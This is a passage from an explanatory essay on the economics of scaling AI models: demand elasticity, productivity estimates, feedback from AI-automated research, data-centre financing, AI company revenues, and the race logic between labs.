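| Most profitable budget | $20 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |

At γ = −1, every dollar after the first $20 billion brings back less than a dollar, but the company would still make an overall profit with any budget up to about $83 billion. A company can therefore spend about four times as much as it should on its largest model and still report that the model was profitable.

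The training bill in the formula covers only the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. If every dollar spent on the final run requires nine dollars of experiments, the best total budget at γ = −1 falls from $20 billion to about $3.8 billion.

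The theory also lets quality grow without limit, because Hao and Merrill treat it as the inverse of the loss above the floor, which goes to infinity as the loss approaches the floor. But in the earlier Chinchilla example, unlimited compute raises the typical probability the model gives the right token only to 18.4 percent. Setting γ to −1 amounts to assuming that customers would pay an unlimited price for that improvement.

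### How fast should the budget grow?

From the growth rates used earlier, 1.37-fold a year for hardware and threefold for training methods, Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the most profitable budget can grow:

| γ | Upper limit | Upper limit if hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.59 times a year | 4.66 times a year |
| 0 | 4.11 times a year | 3 times a year |

They compare these limits with the observed growth in training compute, which is fivefold a year. That growth is below the limit at γ = −1, equal to it at about γ = −0.77, and above it at γ = 0. Since they regard 0 as a reasonable default, they conclude that spending is growing too fast under most values of γ but could be optimal if demand barely diminishes.

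This comparison sets limits on dollars against a fivefold figure that counts operations, which get cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which is below the limit even at γ = 0. The match moves from −0.77 to about −0.6. If hardware stopped improving, though, fivefold growth in compute would mean fivefold growth in cost. The comparison in the last column would then be fair, and spending would exceed both limits.

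The limits are also loose. Hao and Merrill prove one formula for γ = 0 and another for every other value. As γ approaches 0, the general formula gives a limit of 1.37-fold a year, a third of the 4.11 from the special case. Growth of 3.5-fold is far too fast under the 1.37 limit but acceptable under the 4.11 limit. The gap arises because the proof for γ = 0 replaces a slowly growing term with its largest possible value. The general proof also has a problem when γ is negative, because its last step then requires a positive number to be smaller than a negative one. The arithmetic contains an error too, since the printed formula with an exponent of 0.3 gives limits of 8.6 and 4.8 at γ = −1, not the stated 7.59 and 4.66.

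Solving the profit formula itself avoids these problems, if we leave out the small cost of answering customers. At γ = −1, the best budget grows 1.8-fold a year, as mentioned earlier, or 5.5-fold if better methods raise quality as fast as Hao and Merrill assume. At γ = 0, the best budget doesn't grow exponentially. In the example above, it rises by about a quarter in the first year and by less every year after that.

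With a fixed set of customers, 3.5-fold growth would be optimal only if γ were about −1.6, which is steeper than Hao and Merrill allow. If new customers make up the difference instead, the market has to grow about 57 percent a year at γ = −1 and almost triple every year at γ = 0.

All of this assumes the company can find enough text. Once text is the limit, the training bill is 6nD/E, where D is the stock of text, which also fixes the model size n. Hardware that improves 1.37-fold a year therefore lowers the best budget by 27 percent a year. Doubling the stock of text multiplies the best budget by about four, because the model also doubles in size. The rule that extra parameters are useless without extra text exaggerates this effect, because under the Chinchilla formula a company short of text could still gain something from a larger model.

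Hao and Merrill acknowledge that competition could change the most profitable behaviour. A rival with a similar model pushes prices down, which makes a given level of model quality worth less to the company. A company with a slightly worse model can also lose customers that a monopolist would have kept.

### What would show the value of γ

In Hao and Merrill's formula, we could find γ by doubling quality twice and comparing how much each doubling raises the highest price customers will pay. The second increase is 2^(−γ) times the first. If the first is $1 and the second is $2, γ is −1. If the second is also $1, γ is 0, and if it is 50 cents, γ is 1.

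Each doubling takes about 100 times the training compute, so a clean test needs models whose compute spans a factor of 10,000. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown by about that much since 2020. But in those years customers also learned to use the models, companies connected them to tools, and many more people heard of them. Any of these could have raised prices or sales without an improvement in quality, as happened with advertising revenue at Facebook. A better test would use models of different sizes that one company trained in the same way and sold at the same time. It would need each model's loss, price and number of tokens sold, and ideally some random variation in price, to separate the effect of quality from the effect of cost. Companies rarely publish the loss of the models they sell, however.

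Smaller differences in compute give a rough indication. In Merali's second experiment, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the value AI added to people's work by about 1.14. If prices followed value, linear demand would have given a factor of at least 1.4, and a factor of 1.14 would mean that γ is no lower than about −0.38, which would rule out the −0.77 that makes current growth look optimal. But the 1.14 estimate has the weaknesses described earlier, and it leaves out any whole job that a larger model could take over.

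### A small gain for the whole economy

Economists have estimated the value of AI by starting instead with the work people do. The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024). It estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each.

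About 20 percent of American labour tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI. A study of computer vision suggests that AI could perform 23 percent of exposed tasks profitably within ten years. In early experiments, generative AI cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent, or 14.4 percent of total costs once capital is included. Multiplying the three shares (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) gives a cost saving across the economy of 0.66 percent over ten years.

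Acemoglu then lowers this figure because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He classes at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others, which gives at most 0.53 percent. GDP would rise by more, up to 0.90 percent, because companies would also invest more. In June 2026 he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

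Even a small percentage of a large economy can pay for large models. In an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly that of the United States, 0.66 percent is about $200 billion a year. But if the cost of a leading training run, now roughly $500 million, keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run will cost more than that in just under five years. A gain thirty times as large would delay that date by less than three years. Whatever the right estimate is, costs can't follow the present trend for long unless the value of AI also grows several-fold a year.

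The formula also has a limit. A model that did all the exposed tasks for free would save the roughly 53 percent of their cost that goes to labour, adding about 11 percent to TFP. That figure is rough because the formula works best for small savings. Still, an economy with a fixed list of exposed tasks behaves like the case of positive γ, because a better model adds nothing once AI does everything on the list for free. A larger model could then add to TFP only by lengthening the list, a possibility Acemoglu mostly leaves out.

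He discusses new tasks, but argues that some would do harm, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. In one speculative calculation, AI raises GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. He also excludes AI that transforms science, because he thinks that is unlikely within ten years. That exclusion is now the weakest part of the argument, because AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, although a proof doesn't raise output by itself.

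Most of the disagreement about Acemoglu's estimate is over the formula's inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with a 2024 paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula and reached a very different forecast. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.06 percentage points a year with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points from Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses records of how people use Claude. The share of work counted as exposed also depends on the cut-off chosen. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

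National statistics don't settle the question yet. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, and took this as a sign that the benefits of AI had begun to arrive. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and they think the recent rise probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, so today's figures are weak evidence of what a larger model would be worth to companies that used it heavily.

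### Models in which growth pays for itself

Some economic models sit at the opposite extreme, with AI able to replace workers on a growing list of tasks. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, simulates a world economy that spends part of its output on chips and research. More computing power automates more tasks, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more computing. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the simulated economy grows more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion.

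The simulation favors heavy investment because bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth trillions, given that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the exact figures. They call the model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and admit that they can't fully explain why investors spend so much less than the optimal amount in the simulation. When they accounted for uncertainty about how much AI could automate and for research benefits that investors can't capture, the optimal investment fell from 24 to 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending.

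GATE finds the investment that a benevolent planner would choose for everyone, while the company in Hao and Merrill's analysis counts only its own profit. A training run could therefore be worthwhile for the planner but unprofitable for the company.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show that economic growth depends heavily on AI's capability. If AI changes modestly, it adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. If it does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, yet consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. In their view, better models raise the value of AI, but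 with long delays, which matter a great deal to a company that has to repay its investors.

### When AI improves AI

Hao and Merrill leave out the feedback loop that Anthropic hopes to create, in which a better model speeds up research and so raises a and b for its successors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such feedback can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research in other fields makes the growth rate infinite within six years. Growth can't literally become infinite, but the result shows that the feedback in the simulation strengthens over time.

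Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to accelerate without more human researchers or more computing. A 10 percent gain in the efficiency of training methods adds about 0.62 points to Epoch AI's index of test scores, which they use to measure ability. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, the 0.62 points raise research output by roughly 10 percent, which brings another 10 percent gain in efficiency. Above 15 percent per point, each gain is larger than the last, and below it the gains shrink.

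The current figure appears to be at most about 9 percent per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the index rose about 16 points, and 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean about 4 percent per point.

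The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on the assumption that training methods improve threefold a year and research effort grows at the same rate. One of the estimates they list has methods improving tenfold a year when all improvements made after initial training are included. With that figure, the threshold drops to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would exceed it. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that the gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it.

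Even strong feedback would not necessarily favour larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with training compute held constant, so a company that achieved it could improve its models without larger runs. Scale would still matter if new methods worked only in large models, and the researchers cite evidence that past improvements have helped most at large scale. In an extreme version of this case, ability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, but also raising T to 20 makes it 400.

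Research also needs computing for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. They found that it could in their basic analysis, but not when they allowed for experiments that have to be about as large as the leading models. A company that believes the second result has a reason to keep buying chips even if its AI researchers are excellent.

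*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats a more capable model as one that can do a larger share of research tasks, while people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and the other 10 percent are strictly necessary, a thousand researchers with AI can never produce more than ten thousand would without it, however many copies of the model they use. The ceiling is higher if other tasks can partly substitute for the remaining 10 percent. A larger model raises the ceiling, but each copy costs more to run and reaching the ceiling takes a great many copies, so the company also needs methods that make each copy cheaper.

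Faster research could also produce models that are better at research and little else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve training methods from the broad ones that customers pay for. If only the narrow skills accelerate, the company makes cheaper progress on problems a computer can check, but its revenue grows no faster than before. To value the feedback, a company would need to know what share of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers, and how much more those researchers get done with each new model. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the first and only rough survey answers on the second.

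## What do revenues and financing show so far, and who keeps the value?

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold and OpenAI's nearly threefold. Spending on data centres and chips has grown so much that five of the largest technology companies are together on course to invest more cash in 2026 than their businesses generate. Customers are willing to pay for AI, but the companies that build it may keep only a small part of its value.

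### The size of the bill

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data-centre campus, which draws about as much electricity as 850,000 American homes, at around $41 billion. It projects that builders in the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later. The work done between 2025 and 2032 would cost about $10.3 trillion, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

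Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in a March 2026 draft that American railways took about 2.4 percent of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, and that telecommunications took 0.8 percent a year during the fibre glut. The same draft's estimate for the cost of the AI buildout was $8.2 trillion, which rose by a quarter over the next six months. The $8.2 trillion counted announced and planned sites, which companies can still cancel.

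Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together increased their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed, for the first time, the five companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate.

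The table shows four of the five. The plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, and the third-quarter results from Wang Xinlin (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report earnings, three with negative free cash flow"). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.

| | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Cloud growth over a year |
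|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | none | |

Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. All of them expect to spend more in 2027. S&P Global Ratings, which Wang Xinlin cites, forecasts that the biggest builders will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and will not recover until about 2029.

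In Goldman Sachs's baseline projection, AI capital expenditure grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The bank derived this from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales and did not forecast how much customers will use AI. Such a projection shows what suppliers expect to sell, but gives little indication of whether the buyers will get their money back.

### Borrowing against chips

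Companies that can't pay for construction out of income have to borrow or bring in partners. Van Nieuwerburgh describes an arrangement in which a developer or investment fund owns the data centre, borrows against it and leases it to a technology company for many years. Lenders like such deals because the tenant has a strong credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating in March, so they get the same financing indirectly, by renting computing power from companies that have one.

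Leasing keeps most of the cost out of the tenant's capital expenditure, but the tenant still owes the rent. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns only 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, and $2.6 billion for buildings and power. Lenders typically cover 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and power. With a 75 percent loan, the owners lose their entire stake if the property loses a quarter of its value, and a specialised building with no tenant could easily lose that much.

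Chips are worse security for a loan because a newer generation can do the same work for less, which pushes down the rent on older chips even if they still run perfectly. Estimates differ on how long a chip keeps earning money. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers. Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, according to Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*. Storm (2025) warns in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that chips may be obsolete within two or three years.

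The assumed life of the chips also changes reported profits, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. Chips that cost $90 billion reduce profit by $15 billion a year over six years, or by $30 billion a year over three. The investor Michael Burry, whom Dubach cites, estimates that the big companies will understate this expense by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach doubts the precise number but agrees that they will understate the expense.

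The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to another. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, and their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

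"Circular" refers to money that moves between companies in the same industry. Storm's main example is Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which pledged to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer and the customer spends it on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales before anyone outside the industry has bought anything. The deal can still work out if outside customers arrive later, but until then the sales figures overstate demand.

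### What customers have paid so far

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's filing for the share sale. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. The loss also includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

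Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and raised a record $81.3 billion in November. It can therefore meet the early payments even if growth stops, but not the later ones. In a February interview that Dubach quotes, chief executive Dario Amodei said that if he bought computing to suit revenue of $1 trillion and earned only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

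OpenAI is not yet a public company, and its figures come from people who heard them on an investor call. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss was more than $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so comparing their totals directly could mislead.

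Adding cloud companies' revenue to AI developers' revenue counts some money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but the customer spent only $100.

### How much revenue would repay the chips?

Suppose that companies put $800 billion into data centres in one year, two-thirds into chips and other computing equipment and one-third into buildings and power. To recover a sum K over L years with a yearly return r, the owner needs a yearly payment of

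K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

which is the formula for a mortgage. With a 10 percent return, chips that last six years and buildings that last twenty, the $533 billion of chips needs $122 billion a year and the $267 billion of buildings needs $31 billion, about $154 billion in all. Revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and other running costs. If those take half of it, customers must pay $308 billion a year.

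The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. This table gives the yearly revenue needed, in billions of dollars, if running costs always take half:

| Return | Chips last 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 616 | 434 | 289 | 253 |
| 10% | 677 | 492 | 344 | 308 |
| 15% | 741 | 552 | 403 | 367 |

Shortening the chips' life from six years to three raises the required revenue by 60 percent at a 10 percent return. Raising the return from 5 to 15 percent increases it by 45 percent with six-year chips. The $308 billion falls to $220 billion if running costs take 30 percent of revenue and rises to $513 billion if they take 70 percent. Across all combinations of these assumptions, the required revenue ranges from $181 billion to $1.2 trillion a year.

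These payments cover one year of building. If companies spent $800 billion a year for six years, all six years of building would together need about $1.8 trillion a year under the 10 percent, six-year assumptions. Storm cites a similar estimate from the consulting firm Bain, which says AI companies will need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 and expects them to fall $800 billion short.

Other published estimates use simpler arithmetic. The investor David Cahn, in *AI's $1.5T Question*, doubles Nvidia's data-centre sales to get total capital expenditure, then doubles again to allow for a 50 percent margin. He concludes that one year of spending must bring in $1.5 trillion from customers over its lifetime. His calculation leaves out the return investors want for waiting years to recover their money. Storm also cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue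 a year, in perpetuity, for a 10 percent return on everything it builds through 2030. That is exactly 10 percent of $6.5 trillion, which falls within the $5 trillion to $7 trillion the bank expects the building to cost. If the bank calculated it this way, the estimate excludes running costs and chip replacement, and the real requirement is much higher.

So far, cloud revenue has roughly kept pace with capital expenditure. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together took in about $39 billion more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. The five big companies' $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 would need $154 billion a year in revenue under the same 10 percent, six-year assumptions. The match is partly luck, because some of the growth has nothing to do with AI, and some of the spending was on Amazon's warehouses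 or by Meta, which has no cloud business. Keeping pace will also get harder, because spending in 2026 is twice as large and would need a further $308 billion a year.

### Who keeps the value?

The price and quality of the next-best choice limit what a seller can charge. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer if a leading model does it and $8 if a free-to-download model does, and that either model costs $1 to run. Any hosting company can offer the free model, so competition holds its price near $1 and the customer comes out $7 ahead. The leading developer can charge at most $3, which leaves it $2 of the $9 in value that its model creates after running costs. If only the free model improves, so that its work is worth $9.50, the developer can keep at most 50 cents.

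Price competition is visible in the accounts. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue grew by $5.4 billion. Customers kept the $600 million, but their increased usage more than made up for it. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

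History suggests that sellers usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and the rest went mainly to consumers through lower prices. He inferred this from how profits moved with productivity. By his estimate, innovators kept about 7 percent at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year.

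Nordhaus measured profit above the ordinary return on capital, so a data-centre owner who wants only an ordinary return could do well even if innovators keep almost nothing. The share prices of AI developers depend on much higher profits. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion before its share sale. If most of that consists of expected profit above the ordinary return, and Anthropic keeps 2.2 percent of the gains it creates, those gains would have to be worth about $64 trillion, roughly two years of American output. If it keeps 20 percent, gains of about $7 trillion would be enough. Nordhaus's average covers half a century of innovations and may be a poor guide to any one company. A few firms have kept much more, and the valuation depends on Anthropic being one of them.

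PIMCO, an investment firm, similarly thinks share prices across the whole market assume that much of AI's value will come from new ideas and products, beyond making old industries more efficient, and that the AI industry will capture at least some of that value.

Like Nordhaus's work, estimates of what users gain from generative AI suggest that users keep most of the value. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered Americans money to give up generative AI for a month and used the answers to value it. They estimated that American users gained about $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid, while the main sellers' US revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion. Revenue has grown greatly since then, so the split may have changed. The survey also measured the value of having any generative AI at all, which is much greater than the value of the latest model's improvement over the previous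 one.

Suppliers take a share too. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, and Cahn counts half of all capital expenditure as revenue for Nvidia. Storm estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip that costs about $25,000 can bring in $27,000 to $70,000 in rent over three years. A chip maker is paid when it sells the chip, even if the buyer never finds customers.

### When investors and society fare differently

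The break-even example shows how investors can lose while society gains. Suppose customers pay $200 billion a year for the services that the $800 billion of construction makes possible, and those services are worth $500 billion a year to them. After running costs of $100 billion, the owners have $100 billion left, which is $54 billion less than they need, so they lose money. The customers gain $300 billion, and society is $246 billion a year better off after allowing for what the capital could have earned elsewhere.

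Something like this happened with the fibre glut of the 1990s, when builders went bankrupt and users got cheap capacity. Leftover AI chips are less useful, because a chip that sits idle for six years may be worth almost nothing, whereas fibre could stay in the ground for more than a decade until traffic grew. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but they are only a third of the cost.

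Society can also lose while investors gain, if the AI buildout imposes costs on other people that don't appear in AI companies' accounts. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates worldwide, which would make loans more expensive for governments, households and other businesses. Much of that is a transfer, since savers receive the extra interest that borrowers pay. The loss to society comes from the homes and factories that don't get built because credit is too expensive. American states and cities also give up tax revenue to attract data centres, often by exempting their equipment from sales tax.

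Free-to-download models pass value to users by holding prices down. But the Bank warns that people can more easily disable these models' safeguards, which makes advanced AI more useful to criminals. Nobody has published a reliable total for these harms, so the estimates of users' gains are not estimates of social value.

### The case that the money is lost

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in December 2025 that the AI investment boom is a bubble that must burst. He expects revenue to fall far short of costs, and debt to pile up against chips that soon lose their value. He also thinks shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will delay construction, and that larger models will not become reliable enough for important work.

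His best evidence concerns the cost of answering customers. Between late 2022 and August 2025, the price of a million tokens fell from $20 to about $0.40. But a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning. At those prices, the cost of a query doubled from 0.44 cents to 0.88 cents, even though tokens became fifty times cheaper. Longer answers may also be worth more, however, and customers would then accept a higher price for them.

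Other parts of Storm's argument contain mistakes. He writes that 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay, which he calculates as about 4 million people, but the correct figure is 40 million. At $20 a month they would pay $9.6 billion a year, most of OpenAI's $13 billion revenue in 2025. This badly weakens his claim that there is little paid demand from outside the AI industry. He also reports that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on answering queries over seven quarters, against revenue of $6.8 billion. That revenue figure is a minimum, inferred from Microsoft's accounts, and it is hard to reconcile with $13 billion in 2025 alone.

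Revenue growth and rapid improvement in the models since he wrote have both counted against his view. He called it insane to expect OpenAI's revenue to reach $983 billion in 2030, which one investor calculated its plans required. Reaching that figure would require revenue to multiply by about 2.4 every year from 2025. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times what it was a year earlier, so it is ahead of that pace for now, but few companies of any size have sustained such growth for five years.

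His warnings about cost and debt have been more accurate. OpenAI's loss was larger than its revenue, and the companies now depend on borrowing, as he predicted. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices partly recovered.

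### The case that customers will pay

The best evidence for the optimists is that large, established businesses are selling computing capacity at a profit as fast as they can build it. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, and Google's made $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft's commercial customers have signed contracts for another $677 billion of services.

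These profits already account for wear on equipment, but they rely on the companies' own assumptions about how long it lasts. Revenue from contracts also depends on whether customers can pay, as with OpenAI's seven-year agreement to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon.

Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of revenue within five to ten years. The business now brings in about $184 billion a year, so reaching $1 trillion would take growth of 40 percent a year for five years or 18 percent a year for ten. The 18 percent rate is well below its current growth. Amazon's shares fell by about 7 percent after the results.

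Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States will bring the owners of capital revenue with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion (Fortune, 2025). The $10.3 trillion buildout that Van Nieuwerburgh projects has a present value of about $7.4 trillion if spread evenly over eight years and discounted at 8 percent. The central estimate would just cover that investment, the lowest would lose about a third of it, and the highest would return about two and a half times as much. The estimate leaves out revenue from customers abroad, whom American data centres also serve. In October 2025 the analysts were reassured that AI investment was less than 1 percent of GDP, compared with 2 to 5 percent in earlier technology cycles. That reassurance no longer applies, because the buildout is now projected to average 3.63 percent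 of GDP, which is within the earlier range.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that companies invest to maximise their own value, and works backwards from their investment to the economic growth they must expect. The method is useful for learning what the companies believe, but it can't show that they are right. Applied to the fibre companies of 1999, it would have pointed to a surge in traffic, which did come, but too late to save them.

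## Why does the argument become a race?

The same model gets cheaper to build every year, so the case for building it now depends on the fifth step, the premise that whoever reaches a given scale first gains an advantage that later arrivals can't easily take away. Internet companies relied on the same premise in the 1990s, for different reasons.

### What being first might bring

People join a network to reach other people, so newcomers tend to choose the largest one, and a member who leaves loses touch with everyone who stays. A company that expected this had reason to "get big fast" and accept losses along the way.

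The strength of this advantage depends on which network law is right. Suppose a newcomer is choosing between a network of 900,000 members and one of 100,000. If every contact is worth the same, as in Metcalfe's law, the larger network is worth nine times as much to the newcomer, and the smaller one can hardly compete. If the k-th contact is worth 1/k of the first, the larger network is worth only about 18 percent more, and a lower price or a better design could make up the difference.

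A customer who asks an AI model to review a contract gains almost nothing from the model's other users and can take the next contract to a rival. The case for a lasting lead in AI therefore rests on research. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, so a country with a temporary lead might turn it into a "durable advantage". In the policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the company he runs, describes how this could happen. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which let it do more with the same chips, and its models then help build their successors. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months this way.

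Anthropic has another reason for wanting America ahead, which would hold even if the lead were temporary. The company expects the Chinese Communist Party to use powerful AI to automate surveillance and repression, which now require many people. It also says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds security flaws in software, the party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months might be enough to do that. Even so, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line at which one side wins.

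### Reading a rival's budget off the curve

Amodei illustrates scaling laws with invented figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. If a company with a $100 million model learns that a rival has ordered $1 billion of computing, it can expect the rival's next model to solve 80 percent, provided the pattern continues. That forecast gives the company a reason to order chips before the rival's model exists, instead of waiting to see whether the gamble pays off, and the rival can make the same calculation about that order.

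Chips are also easier for outsiders to count than research ideas. Amodei took a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of one Nvidia generation and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. On his hypothetical scaling curve, that difference corresponds to 6 to 10 percentage points.

He also used the curve to argue for government policy. He argued that companies respond to cheaper training by building better models, not by spending less, because more intelligent models have such great economic value. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and concluded that export controls on chips would decide whether China had it as well. The first part of this argument depends on the economic value of more intelligent models, which loss doesn't measure.

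### Two companies and a table

Consider two companies, A and B, that compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, they share it equally. If only one races, it takes $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Any racing brings a 20 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. Their expected earnings, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B slows down | B races |
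|---|---|---|
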